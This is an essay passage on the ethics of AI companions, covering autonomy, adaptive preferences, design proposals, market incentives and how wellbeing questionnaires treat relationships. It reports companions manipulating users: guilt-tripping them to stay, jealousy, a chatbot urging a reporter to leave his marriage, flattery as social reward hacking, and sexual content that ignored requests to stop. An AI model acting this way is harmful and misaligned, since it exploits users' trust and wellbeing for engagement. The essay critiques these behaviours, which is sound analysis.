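This needn't rule out romance as fiction. A user who asks for a character that says "I missed you" is no more deceived than someone at a play. The company only has to be honest outside the fiction, and the companion should break character when the user sincerely asks.

The timing of information matters too. None of the thirteen people in Lee and colleagues' study set out to find romance, and some had started with job applications or creative writing. Vera, an unemployed woman of 44 interviewed in *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (Tait, 2026), said her relationship with a persona of the chatbot Claude "just kind of happened". A notice at sign-up reaches such people before they have a relationship to think about. They would need the information again some weeks in,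 or when the conversation turns romantic. People also drift into human relationships and decide later whether to stay.

That makes it especially important that users can leave easily. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the lack of natural endpoints, such as a move to another city, among the dangers of these relationships. At a minimum, users should be able to cancel without an argument and take their conversations with them. But *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) documents companions that try to hold on to users, sometimes in ways that resemble abusive relationships, and *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* found only four platforms that let users export their full chat history. These protections would also help people when a company shuts down their companion. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reports that the Chinese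 draft called for easy exits and responsible shutdowns, yet users of the two largest platforms got about ten days' notice.

Mill excluded children from his principle, so the argument does not support selling a virtual girlfriend to a fourteen-year-old, and companies that use it need a reliable way to check age. He also accepted restrictions on sellers of alcohol because they profit from their customers' excessive drinking. A defender of autonomy can therefore support strict rules for companies that earn more the longer people use their products, while leaving adult users alone.

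### Adaptive preferences

The main objection is that a user's wants may result from bad circumstances. In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Philosophers call wants adjusted to fit a person's options **adaptive preferences**. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) describes two lines of criticism. Jon Elster argued that such preferences are not autonomous because they form without the person noticing, unlike a deliberate decision to change what one wants. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen worried more about justice. Someone who has long lived with deprivation may learn to want very little, and a government that looked only at her satisfaction would conclude that she needed no help.

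Some users of AI companions do sound like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. One 43-year-old man stopped looking for human dates after he started using Replika. He explains that people "all have baggage", and mentions pets he might be allergic to.

In 2009 the philosopher Donald Bruckner argued that our preferences ordinarily give us some reason to act on them, and that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love teaching hasn't made an error. Bruckner's test is whether the person endorses the preference on reflection. He thought that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding, but admitted that philosophers still needed a better account of what counts as reflection. He also distinguished a change in taste, as when a fox stops caring for grapes, from a false belief,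 such as the fox thinking that ripe grapes are sour.

By this test, the divorced man's preference is fine if he has thought about it and prefers life with his child and his Replika to dating. If he has talked himself into believing that no bearable woman exists, he is mistaken, and a friend should tell him so. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* describes another possible error, in which people change what their reasons for a preference mean. For example, a lonely man might want someone who understands him, and gradually come to mean by this someone who never disagrees.

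Other users fail Bruckner's test by their own account. One person in the study of Character.AI users, *The Rise of AI Companions: Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, called chatbots "an unhealthy coping mechanism for loneliness". Another said that relying on them made it harder to seek help from friends, family or professionals. Helping these people cut down wouldn't be paternalistic if they asked for help.

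When a preference comes from poor options, the objection supports less interference than it seems to. Even if the disabled woman prefers Replika only because human company is so hard for her to get, taking it away won't make that company easier to get. Nussbaum and Sen's argument is a reason to improve her options and to avoid treating her contentment as proof that she has enough.

Wants shaped by the product are more worrying, because the product can also shape how users judge those wants. The same woman has a second Replika, a "mentor", which she treats almost as a relationship counsellor for the first. Another user asked her Replika whether unconditional love meant it should tell her to delete the app. It answered that it wanted a vacation of about a week, and she was heartbroken and pleaded for forgiveness. If a company tunes a companion to keep users, and the companion then helps them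 decide whether to stay, their endorsement is weak evidence. It would be stronger if they still wanted the companion after learning how the company tuned it and spending a few weeks away.

Nearly all love depends on limited options and on the influence of the person loved. People marry someone from their town or office, then come to enjoy that person's music and jokes. *Rationality and Reflective Endorsement* (2008) discusses Liz Harman's argument that loving someone as they are can make us prefer the actual world to one that would be better in every important respect. For example, parents might not wish that their grown child had been born without a disability, because the child would then have become a very different person. If every preference produced by an attachment were suspect, parental love would be suspect too. The philosopher Dale Dorsey concludes that when an adaptive preference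 is bad, something other than its being adaptive must make it bad.

He seems to be right, so the objection holds only if something else is wrong with the user's preference. It might rest on a false belief, be one the user would reject on reflection, or come from hidden influence by someone who profits. These faults rightly count against people's feelings for romance scammers and cult leaders. They count against loving an AI or relying heavily on one only when they are actually present. With AI companions, the most common fault is probably hidden influence. Spouses also shape each other's wants, but mostly in the open, whereas a company could test different goodbye messages on half a million users to find out which one keeps them from leaving.

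## The case for limiting or refusing AI companionship

On the autonomy view, a company has done its duty to adults once it is honest with them and lets them leave. Critics think this asks too little, because a companion can be bad for people who knew what they were choosing. Some, the reformers, want companies to redesign companions to support the rest of the user's life. Market critics doubt that a business that makes its money from lonely people will ever build such a companion. A few people would refuse AI companionship altogether, whoever builds it.

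### Needs instead of preferences

Kirk and colleagues describe socioaffective alignment as a response to the way a companion can change its user's preferences. A companion designed to satisfy those preferences can do so by giving the user what he wants or by changing his preferences to match what it provides. Kirk and colleagues also warn of social reward hacking, in which an AI uses social cues such as flattery to do well on its objective in ways that harm the user's longer-term wellbeing.

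Kirk and colleagues find a more stable target in basic psychological needs theory, which holds that everyone needs competence, autonomy and relatedness to be well, whatever they happen to want. Competence is the experience of mastering something, and includes the ability to change one's own situation. Autonomy is the ability to make choices that are truly one's own. Relatedness is the experience of belonging and feeling connected to others. Kirk and colleagues describe a dilemma for each need.

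The help a person wants now can keep her from building skills she will need later. Suppose a woman dreads disagreeing with her boss, so her companion writes all her difficult emails. She is grateful every time, but after a year she finds such emails harder to write than before. A companion that asked her for a first draft would annoy her at the time but probably leave her better off. Kirk and colleagues call this kind of obstacle "friction by design". They also think it is acceptable for a companion to try to persuade users to adopt better habits, provided its arguments are honest and the user wants such help.

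AI companions raise a problem for autonomy because, as Kirk and colleagues admit, it is hard in practice to tell a legitimate change of mind from undue influence. They quote a blogger who fell in love with an AI character without expecting or wanting to, and who wrote, "I never thought I could be so easily emotionally hijacked." The blogger chose to chat each evening, but falling in love didn't feel like a choice. People also take advice more readily from someone they feel close to, so they may give a companion's opinion about a job or a house move more weight than it deserves.

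The need for relatedness can bring a person's ties with an AI into conflict with their ties with people. Sometimes the conflict is direct, as when chatbots have told users to leave their wives. It can also develop gradually. A man whose companion always takes his side may lose patience with a brother who doesn't, see him less often, and come to rely on the companion's view of their quarrel.

A developer still can't determine from this how much later skill is worth giving up for comfort now. Kirk and colleagues mostly ask for research on real relationships with AI, and for oversight that flags unhealthy patterns early and helps users notice aspects of the relationship they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

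### What an acceptable companion would have to do

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, are more specific. They ask which values make relationships between people appropriate, and then what an AI assistant would have to do to avoid violating them. By "appropriate" they only mean "not inappropriate", which leaves people free to decide what else they want from an AI. Their conditions apply to any assistant that someone forms a relationship with, including a tutor or a work tool. They pair each of four values with a type of risk:

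| Value | Risk to the user | Example | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Direct emotional or physical harm | A companion says yes when a user asks whether to self-harm | Test for harmful replies and bad advice before release, and keep monitoring afterwards |
| Flourishing | Fewer chances to grow | A companion agrees with everything, so the user never has to reconsider | Study how far to personalise it, and whether to limit time spent with it |
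| Autonomy | Exploitation of emotional dependence | An attached user shares private data that he would otherwise keep to himself | Never design for dependence, and test for it anyway |
| Care | Practical dependence without commitment from the developer | A visually impaired user skips a support programme because his assistant helps him get around, and the company then withdraws the assistant | Prepare for a shutdown, and work with users and experts |

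An AI presumably can't care about anyone, so the duty of care falls on the company. Manzini and colleagues suggest borrowing therapists' professional norms, which combine friendliness with emotional distance. They see a case against any relationship whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits, though they don't require a relationship to do good all the time.

They also concede that someone may want a companion because it isn't like a person, which weakens the analogy with human friendship. We would worry about a human friend who never needed anything from us, but a woman who has spent all day looking after a sick parent might want half an hour with a companion that needs nothing from her.

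*Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, by Knox and colleagues, takes traits of the companion, such as jealousy, and traces them back to possible causes and forward to possible harms. The possible causes include engagement targets, rushed product cycles, and training data with many depictions of insecure lovers. The paper analyses four traits in detail and another fourteen briefly.

One of the four is the lack of natural endpoints, so the user has to be the one who leaves, which some find very hard. One Replika user wondered how the companion would "go on without me", then stopped talking to it for about a day. Knox and colleagues suggest companions that grow more independent or reach the end of their own story, like the Tamagotchi virtual pets that grew up, found a partner and moved out.

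Another is high attachment anxiety, which means neediness and jealousy. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a reporter that he wasn't happily married, because he wasn't with the chatbot. One Replika user reported that their companion preferred them not to date anyone else, and other companions put emotional pressure on people who try to say goodbye. Knox and colleagues would replace this behavior with remarks like "Enjoy your time with friends!" This is the easiest of their proposals to accept, because users would lose almost nothing and those who enjoy jealousy as fiction could still ask for it.

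Knox and colleagues' ideas about endings are harder to accept. They count it as a harm both when a relationship never ends and when a company ends it by closing the product. Many users would probably experience a scripted farewell as the company taking their companion away, and Knox and colleagues expect some to object "vehemently". An adult who is still content with a companion after five years seems entitled to keep it, so companies should probably offer endings without imposing them.

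Much of the framework is conjecture, as Knox and colleagues acknowledge. They included a trait if they found it plausibly harmful, and some of their examples come from films and novels. Their definition of harm is also broad. A companion harms someone if it leaves him worse off than he would have been without it or with a more responsibly designed one. Taken literally, this means a companion that raises a user's life satisfaction from 5 to 6 has harmed him if a more responsibly designed one would have raised it to 7. They say they don't count a mere failure to benefit someone as harm, but it isn't clear how their definition excludes it.

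### Is a list of needs only a longer score?

Someone who wants developers to tune companions for wellbeing could say that the reformers want the same thing, only with more variables measured. Researchers already score the basic needs. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) uses data from AI companion users who answered an adapted questionnaire on how far their need for relatedness was satisfied. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026) had four chatbots advise simulated people who had just learned of a relative's dementia diagnosis. Another AI then rated how well the conversations supported the basic needs. A company could average such ratings and train on the result.

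If an AI companion were judged by a combined score for users' psychological needs, gains on one need could hide losses on another. Relatedness would be especially easy to game if it were measured only by how connected users feel, since an AI could increase that feeling while their friends drifted away. Kirk and colleagues say that companions may satisfy the need for relatedness "in some ways".

One reply is that a score that includes more measures is still an improvement. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of emotional companionship in Chinese and English, separates how warm a companion sounds from whether it helps. Models built for role-play were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom, and a single rating for warmth would have rewarded them. This is a good reason to measure several things, but people who favour wellbeing scores can accept that, and many already do.

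The better reply is that several of the reformers' conditions concern how a company treats its users, which wellbeing scores can't measure. Imagine two lonely men who rejoin their old choir and end the year with identical scores on everything. One man's companion openly encouraged him to go, while the other's pretended to be hurt whenever he stayed at home. Only the second man has grounds to complain that his companion undermined his autonomy. The men's scores also couldn't show whether the company had a plan for shutting down.

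Knox and colleagues rely even less on wellbeing scores to judge AI companions. Their list of potentially harmful traits includes the "ability to offer healthier relationships than humans can". If companions became so good that people largely gave up on each other, some measures of individual wellbeing might improve. Someone who cared only about those measures would have to count the change as a gain, but Knox and colleagues would still ask whether it was a loss.

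The list is more than a score, but it doesn't rank its conditions. When the tired carer asks her companion just to agree with her tonight, concern for her growth favours some pushback, which may conflict with respect for her autonomy. Manzini and colleagues don't think every user should have to want self-improvement, which suggests that autonomy takes priority here, though they give no general rule. The conditions work best where they forbid particular conduct, such as feigning distress to keep someone talking, because a company can follow such a rule without measuring anyone's needs.

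### Cruel companionship

A critic of the market could agree with every item on these lists and still ask why a company would adopt them. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) argue that the problem is how companion apps make money. Lonely people download an app to feel less lonely, but the company earns more from users who stay and grow attached than from users who make friends and cancel, so it has a reason to deepen users' attachment even when this leaves them worse off. They call this the engagement-wellbeing paradox, because the company can profit from prolonging the loneliness it claims to treat.

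Those who favor limits accept that the interests of company and user overlap at first, since few people will pay for a companion they dislike. Those interests diverge when more attachment still benefits the company but no longer helps the user. Ordinary product testing could push attachment past that point even if nobody at the company intends it.

The word "cruel" comes from the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's term "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises a good life but gets in the way of one. Muldoon and Parke think companions can do this in three ways. Constant affirmation makes the user increasingly attached, until leaving is hard. The company also has more power than the user, because it can change the companion's personality or price whenever it likes, and only the user can get hurt. An easy companion may also replace the more difficult relationships that would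 have met the user's needs, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evidence on social effects mixed.

Muldoon and Parke also object that the apps sell intimacy in instalments. Many are free at first but charge for romance, sex or a richer personality, so the company profits by making users want to be closer. Some users have received a voice message they had to pay to hear, with a note that it felt "a bit intimate" to send one for the first time. A study of Replika's Google Play reviews found about 800 reports of unwanted sexual content from companions that ignored requests to stop. Muldoon and Parke also criticise advertisements aimed at lonely men and people with childhood trauma.

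Critics argue that AI companion companies are partly selling an old picture of women and some racial minorities as obliging servants. Users can choose a companion's ethnicity from a menu, and the typical AI girlfriend is always available and has no needs of her own. A man who gets used to this may come to expect it from women. This effect is plausible but untested, and not every popular companion is docile. For example, Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend".

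Muldoon and Parke also object on political grounds. They argue that as governments cut mental health services and community centres, companies sell subscriptions in their place, and loneliness starts to look like a private problem that a product can solve. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) raises a similar concern about people who are lonely because of disability, stigma or irregular working hours. But neither work shows that companions make governments spend less on these people, and withdrawing the companions wouldn't restore the services that were cut.

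*Cruel companionship* is a work of theory, and we can't tell from 800 complaints how common the behaviour is. But *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) supports its account of how companies design these apps. That study examined five popular companion apps and found many dark patterns (interface tricks that work against the user), along with game-like features that reward people for coming back. The number of active apps rose from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025, so competition for users is presumably fierce.

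The case for limiting or refusing AI companionship is weaker in its claims about what happens to users. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, reports good, neutral and bad outcomes from the same systems, depending on the emotional state users brought to them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which word games were more habit-forming than a companion.

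Muldoon and Parke grant that these dynamics don't affect every user, and say that they are describing a structural feature of the apps. That answer is fair up to a point, since a casino has bad incentives even though most of its visitors don't gamble to excess. But they also write that companions keep users "in a state of managed survival". That claim goes further than the incentives can support, because an incentive can only make such an outcome more likely.

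### Therapists, dating apps and novels

If it is wrong to make money from people's loneliness, many other businesses look wrong too. A therapist who charges by the hour loses income when a client recovers, and a dating app loses two customers when it produces a lasting couple. Jane Austen's publishers have surely made money from lonely readers, whose affection she can't return.

Therapists are the easiest to defend against the charge of profiting from people who keep coming back. They owe their clients a duty of care, and their profession can punish those who prolong treatment unnecessarily. A therapist with a waiting list also loses very little when a client gets better, because someone else can take the appointment. The company behind a companion app can serve any number of users at once, so it gains nothing when one leaves.

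Muldoon and Parke accept the comparison with dating apps. They group dating apps with AI companions and social media because all three offer a purchase as the answer to a social problem. This is consistent, but the pattern alone proves little. Many happy couples met on apps whose owners would have earned more if the couples had stayed single. A bad incentive is a reason to watch a company closely, but it doesn't show whether the product is good.

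A one-sided relationship isn't necessarily exploitative, as novels show. But a novel is the same for every reader, and it ends. An AI companion can adapt its replies to keep a particular user from leaving, and the company that runs it can change the character partway through the relationship to sell an upgrade.

The exploitation argument holds only if the seller earns more when a customer's need persists, the product can adapt to each customer in ways that prolong that need, and no one holds the seller accountable. Many companion apps seem to meet all three conditions. But the first depends on pricing and the third on law, and both can change.

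Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 per hour of use from subscriptions, and could earn five times that with advertising like that on social media. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours a night would bring in about $1.80 a month from subscriptions, or $9 from advertising. Each extra hour adds revenue when an app relies on advertising, but only computing costs when users pay a flat monthly fee. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), whose first author is promoting an AI product, argues that Muldoon and Parke's critique doesn't yet make this sort of distinction, and that very heavy users on flat-rate plans would bankrupt a companion service.

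A flat fee removes a company's incentive to keep users up until two in the morning, but the company still has reason to keep them subscribed next year, and a user who no longer feels lonely may well cancel. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* itself treats resisting engagement for its own sake as an ongoing discipline, which no type of product guarantees.

A bigger problem with Muldoon and Parke's argument is its narrow scope. They leave out general-purpose models such as ChatGPT because the financial incentives behind them are markedly different, but most people who use AI for company use these models. Even if the argument is right about companion apps, it covers only a small part of AI companionship. The difference in incentives may not last, since general assistants also compete for subscribers and have been becoming more relationship-seeking.

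### Refusing companions that nobody profits from

If a charity offered a free AI companion, with no advertising and no interest in how long anyone used it, the exploitation argument would not apply, but some people would still refuse it.

*AI Companions: Lessening Loneliness or Circumventing Connection?*, an essay from the Gibbons Institute at the Catholic University of America, argues that people who spend too much time with an AI companion may learn to neglect the needs and plans of others, because the companion has no inner life and so has none of its own. A companion also offers a refuge to people whom others have hurt, which can discourage them from risking getting close to people again. Muldoon and Parke say that people find purpose in caring for someone, and that an AI gives them nobody to care for.

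Many users look after their companions and feel guilty when they don't. They may get plenty of practice at caring, but for something that probably doesn't need it, while their neighbours do need care. Knox and colleagues see a separate danger in this bond, and worry that people might be too fond of a companion to let anyone switch it off, even if they believed it was dangerous.

This is a good argument against living mainly among AIs, but a much weaker one against talking to an AI for half an hour after visiting a neighbour, and the essay objects to "excessive" socialising. The Harvard researchers who want developers to stop making relational chatbots altogether need the stronger claim that moderate use does similar damage over time, or that most people won't stay moderate. They would also have to address general assistants. People grew attached to ELIZA, so banning companion apps would leave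 much of the attachment in place.

### Who would enforce the redesign

The reformers' best reply to the market critics is that people will befriend these systems anyway, so someone has to work out how the systems should behave. The market critics can answer that good advice is easy to give. *The Code That Binds Us* has six authors, five of whom list a Google affiliation, but nobody at Google or elsewhere is required to follow its recommendations. If only one company adopted them, it might lose its users to a more flattering rival.

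After families sued over harm to teenagers, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in late 2025. According to *CompanionBench*, the company settled five such suits in principle in January 2026. In *Move fast and break people?*, Bakir and McStay (2025) studied the first of these cases, which followed a teenage user's suicide. They blame what they call dishonest anthropomorphism, among other things, and call for changes to both design and governance. Companies can change, then, when harm leads to costly lawsuits. But Knox and colleagues point out that American courts offer little to people whose injuries are purely emotional, and an adult who slowly loses touch with his friends will have trouble proving even an emotional injury.

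In *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, Figueroa (2026) calls the business "affection as a service" and proposes a narrower rule, a legal ban on undisclosed advertising in intimate conversations. A user who tells his companion that Sundays are the worst reasonably takes its answer as concern. If the answer recommends a whisky brand that paid for the mention, the company has abused his trust. The ban would be fairly easy to write, and people who disagree about nearly everything else concerning AI companions could support it.

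It would also make companies less tempted to adopt advertising, as social media did. But a company that obeyed it would still lose a subscriber whenever its companion helped someone stop needing a companion. Kuyda's idea of donations that reflect how much a companion has helped would better address that problem, if a company could survive on them.

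## How individual wellbeing scores treat relationships

Whether donations, lawsuits or conscience push a company to care about its users' wellbeing, the company still has to measure it. Psychologists wrote the usual questionnaires before anyone had to ask whether a friend was a person. Nearly all of them produce **individual-level metrics**, which are scores based only on a person's answers about their own life, without asking anyone else, such as a relative.

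Scoring only one person's wellbeing does little harm if the subject is sleep or mood. Relationships are harder to score this way, because someone else has a stake in them and because part of their value may not show up in how either person feels.

### What the questionnaires contain

The shortest wellbeing score is a single question: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) advises national statistics offices to keep this question if they have room for only one. An OECD annex (2025) reports that 89% of member countries already collect it. The guidelines also include a question about satisfaction with "your personal relationships", but as an extra for surveys with space for it.

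Per Bech developed the WHO-5 in the 1990s, and WHO (2024) now publishes it. People report how often in the past two weeks they have felt cheerful, calm and active, woken up rested, and had days full of things that interest them. Each answer earns 0 to 5 points, and multiplying the total by four gives a score out of 100. A score below 50 is a reason to check for depression or another mental health condition. No item mentions another person. A companion that keeps its user typing until two in the morning might lower his score on the sleep item, but one that keeps him from calling his sister would affect his score only if losing touch with her also lowered his mood or energy.

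The UCLA Loneliness Scale covers relationships, but largely how they feel. On the revised version from 1980, which UCLA reproduces, people rate how often they have felt that "I lack companionship" or "There are people who really understand me". Because it has 20 items, researchers often use something shorter. One version has eight items, and another scale, which Carnegie Mellon University describes, has three, on feeling isolated, feeling left out and lacking companionship.

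*Reclassifying the UCLA ‘Loneliness’ Scales* argues that researchers are wrong to treat the three-item and 20-item scales as interchangeable, as they often do. Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues analysed answers from 21,589 participants in a British survey about touch. In their view, the 20-item scale measures the experience of loneliness and a person's appraisal of their social network about equally, while the three-item scale measures only the experience. If so, a companion that eased the feeling without changing the network would look better on the three-item scale. In research on AI companionship, the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn have already got different results on two measures.

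The Lubben Social Network Scale comes closest to counting a person's relationships. Researchers designed it to gauge isolation in older adults, according to Boston College's *Description of the LSNS*. Brandeis University's *Lubben Social Network Scale* notes that scores correlate with depressive symptoms, physical health and mortality. The six-item form asks people how many relatives they see or hear from at least once a month, how many they can talk to about private matters and how many they could call on for help, then repeats the questions for friends. Answers are grouped as none, one, two, three or four, five to eight, and nine or more, so a woman who goes from eight close friends to five keeps the same score.

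A 12-item version also covers what other people want from the respondent, including how often relatives and friends come to the respondent with their own important decisions. The six-item form, which Kirk, Davidson and their co-authors used in their month-long British trial, leaves this out.

The broadest of these instruments is the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, which Rong Su, Louis Tay and Ed Diener published in 2014. The University of Illinois describes it as having 54 items in 18 subscales. Some of the items concern what a person does for others. CIC's *Brief Inventory of Thriving* (2025), for example, includes "I look for ways to help my neighbors when they are in need" and "I invite my neighbors to my home".

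Few studies have room for 54 items. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, a study of 1,131 Character.AI users, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) picked six and averaged them, one each for life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. For each topic, they chose the item whose answers had best tracked the rest of its group. This is a sensible way to shorten a questionnaire, but it meant using "I feel lonely" rather than "There is no one I feel close to", which tracks the other loneliness items less well in the item table of the *Comprehensive and Brief Inventory of Thriving*. None of the six items covers anything the user does for someone else.

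### Whether an AI can count as support

A user who says he has plenty of support may be thinking of his companion. How easily he can do so depends on the wording:

| Questionnaire | Item | Could a user be thinking of an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | Satisfaction with "life as a whole" | The item names nobody, so an AI can raise the answer |
| WHO-5 | "I have felt calm and relaxed" | The item names nobody, so an AI can raise the answer |
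| UCLA, 8 and 20 items | "I can find companionship when I want it" | Yes, on a natural reading |
| UCLA, 20 items | "There are people who really understand me" | Only if he thinks of the AI as a person |
| Lubben, 6 and 12 items | Number of friends he can talk to about private matters | Yes, if he calls the AI a friend |
| Lubben, 12 items | How often friends bring him their own important decisions | Hardly, except in role-play |
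| Thriving | "There are people who give me support and encouragement" | Only if he thinks of the AI as a person |
| Thriving | "There is no one I feel close to" | Yes, he might disagree because of the AI |

A person's answers to a single loneliness scale can indicate both companionship and isolation. The eight-item UCLA Loneliness Scale includes "I can find companionship when I want it" and "People are around me but not with me". The third version of the full scale, excerpted on SPARQtools, keeps the companionship item and adds one about having "people you can talk to". A housebound Replika user might truthfully answer "often" about companionship and "rarely" about having people to talk to.

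Respondents may also count AI companions when answering the Lubben items, which refer to relatives and friends, because many users call their companions friends. About half of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study described their chatbots in terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". One user felt that they were getting a new friend after losing someone close, according to the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

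We can't tell from the wording how companion users fill in the form. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply by asking a few dozen of them to think aloud as they answer.

An easy remedy is to ask about people and AIs separately. Zhang and colleagues asked Lubben's question about private matters once each for relatives, friends and chatbots. The average answer for chatbots was about two. Separate questions are better than telling respondents to leave AIs out, which would discard the information needed to find out whether support from an AI helps people.

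### Relationships as a cause of the score or part of it

A relationship matters to a person's life satisfaction or WHO-5 score only through its effect on their answers. Suppose a man's weekly call with his sister raises his life satisfaction by 0.3 points, and chatting with an AI companion instead would raise it by 0.4. Judged by his score alone, he should stop calling her. A hedonist can accept that conclusion, at least if the effect on his sister is also counted. To most other people, it seems to value his sister only for how she makes him feel.

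In practice, human relationships get some protection because they have a large effect on the score. Zhang and colleagues found that users with more relatives and friends to confide in had clearly higher wellbeing. Part of that link is built in, since their wellbeing score includes items on support and loneliness, but decades of other research has also found a link. A company that wanted satisfied users over several years would therefore usually have to leave their friendships intact, but only as long as human relationships raise the score more than software does.

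Including an item about relationships in a wellbeing score gives them some weight of their own. Answers to such items do reflect how relationships are going. The OECD cites research in which dissatisfaction with a marriage predicted divorce, for example. But a gain on another item can still offset a loss in relationships, for instance if a companion replaced a user's friends and left her feeling less lonely. Satisfaction with relationships can also rise simply because someone has come to expect less from people.

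The OECD has a newer, experimental set of questions about how well a person's family is doing, the person's impact on others, and feelings that only make sense in relation to other people, such as compassion and envy. Statisticians in New Zealand first developed the family question for a survey of Māori wellbeing. Answers to it correlate strongly with life satisfaction but have somewhat different causes. People's own health and money matter more for their life satisfaction than for how well they think their family is doing.

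These questions would be a useful addition to any test of a companion, but they still rely on one person's account. A husband who hasn't noticed that his wife is unhappy will report that the family is doing well.

### Value that nobody feels

A **relational good** is something valuable that exists only between people, such as mutual care or being known by a friend. A person can feel cared for without being cared for, so the feeling is at best evidence of care. Two thought experiments suggest that this difference matters for how well a life goes.

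In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick described an experience machine that would stimulate its user's brain while he floated in a tank, making him think and feel that he was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in for life, and concluded that we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. He stipulated that everyone else can plug in too, so nobody can explain their refusal by saying that their family needs them.

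In a 1994 paper, Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies content, believing that his wife and children love him, that his community respects him and that his business is doing well. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so that they could borrow the car, the neighbours wanted his donations, and his partner was stealing from the company. On his last day he would have rated his life satisfaction 10 out of 10, and so would a man with the same beliefs whose family really loved him. Most people think the man with the loving family had the better life. If they are right, no questionnaire about feelings or satisfaction can detect what the businessman lacked.

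Kagan was less certain what to conclude. He suggested that the businessman's *life* may have gone badly without the man himself being any worse off, since the deception did not change his body or mind.

Neither example fits AI companions exactly. People who talk to a companion are having a real conversation, its advice may be good, and most of them know that it is software. A user who thinks his companion feels nothing, and doesn't mind, isn't deceived about being loved. The businessman is more like a user who believes his companion when it claims to have missed him, especially if the company encouraged the belief. For the user who isn't deceived, the remaining question is whether a friend has to care back, and measuring wellbeing can't answer that.

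Many philosophers also doubt that our reaction to the experience machine shows what Nozick thought. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the example by asking students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine, and to choose whether to stay or return to their real lives. Of those told that they were really prisoners, 87% chose to stay, compared with 46% of those told nothing about their real lives and 50% of those told that they were really rich artists in Monaco. If people cared mainly about being in touch with reality, nearly all of the students in the last group should have left. De Brigard concluded that status quo bias, a preference for whatever one already has, explains much of the reluctance to plug in.

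This finding is a good reason not to put much weight on how many people refuse Nozick's offer, but it doesn't show that feelings are all that matters. Status quo bias favours staying, yet about half the students who knew nothing about their real lives chose to leave, even though this meant giving up everyone they thought they knew. Some of those who stayed may have done so out of loyalty to the people in the simulation, which isn't a hedonist's reason. The finding also doesn't weaken Kagan's example, because there we only compare two men's lives and nobody has to give up a familiar one.

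A welfarist can accept part of Kagan's point and still base wellbeing on satisfaction. L. W. Sumner argued in 1996 that a person's happiness with their life counts as wellbeing only if it is informed and autonomous. On this view, the businessman's 10 doesn't count, because he would have withdrawn it if he had known the truth. Researchers could test companion users' scores in a similar way by telling users how the company tunes the companion, then asking for their scores again a few weeks later. If the scores didn't fall, they probably didn't depend on false beliefs about the companion.

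### Adding up everyone's scores

A **third-party effect** is a gain or loss to someone other than the user, such as a spouse or friend. A user's wellbeing score leaves these effects out unless they in turn affect the user. The straightforward welfarist answer is to survey the other people too and add up the results.

A convenient unit for this is the **WELLBY**, one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. The British Treasury has accepted it as a way to value the effects of public policy since 2021. The total is

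WELLBYs = sum over everyone affected of (change in life satisfaction × years it lasts)

Suppose a widower who lives alone starts using an AI companion, and his life satisfaction is 0.5 points higher for a year. He also calls his family less and leaves birthday parties early, and his brother, son and daughter each end up 0.2 points lower. A company that surveyed only its user would record a gain of 0.5 points, even though the family's total life satisfaction fell by 0.1.

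Now suppose that the daughter used to answer her father's calls at midnight, several times a week, before getting up for work. The companion takes over the midnight calls, and she gains 0.3 from the relief instead of losing 0.2:

| Person | Everyone misses him | Daughter gets relief |
|---|---|---|
| Widower | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Brother | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Son | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Daughter | −0.2 | +0.3 |
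| **Total** | **−0.1** | **+0.4** |

The total becomes positive even if she is worse off, as long as she loses less than 0.1. How long the effects last also matters. If the widower gets used to the companion and his gain disappears after six months, but all three relatives miss him for the full year, the total falls to 0.25 − 0.6 = −0.35.

Both kinds of third-party effect seem to occur. In the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, one Character.AI user reports no longer talking to her husband. Another reports that a partner became jealous and resentful, which led to an argument but didn't stop the chats. Other users valued being able to vent without bothering anyone, and one said that chatbots made Dungeons & Dragons more fun for the human players as well. These are individual comments, so they can't show which effect is more common, or whether users'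 friends were glad to hear less venting. The researchers didn't survey users' partners, though many could have been affected, since 59.5% of the people in the study were in a romantic relationship.

Summing the wellbeing scores of everyone affected is better than counting only the user's, though it has its own problems. Critics who raise third-party effects tend to forget that the sum can also favour AI companions.

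One difficulty is deciding whom to include. A neighbour who would have become the widower's friend next spring also loses something, but she will never know it, and researchers cannot survey her about it.

A sum also counts every hurt feeling, including those that Mill thought should not restrict anyone's freedom. A brother may be unhappy only because he finds AI companions disgusting, and a WELLBY total doesn't distinguish his distress from that of a son whose father no longer calls. Even when relatives lose something through neglect, they may not have been entitled to it. Perhaps the widower used to babysit every weekend and has found something he would rather do. A negative total is therefore a reason to look at who lost what, but on the autonomy view it isn't yet a reason to interfere.

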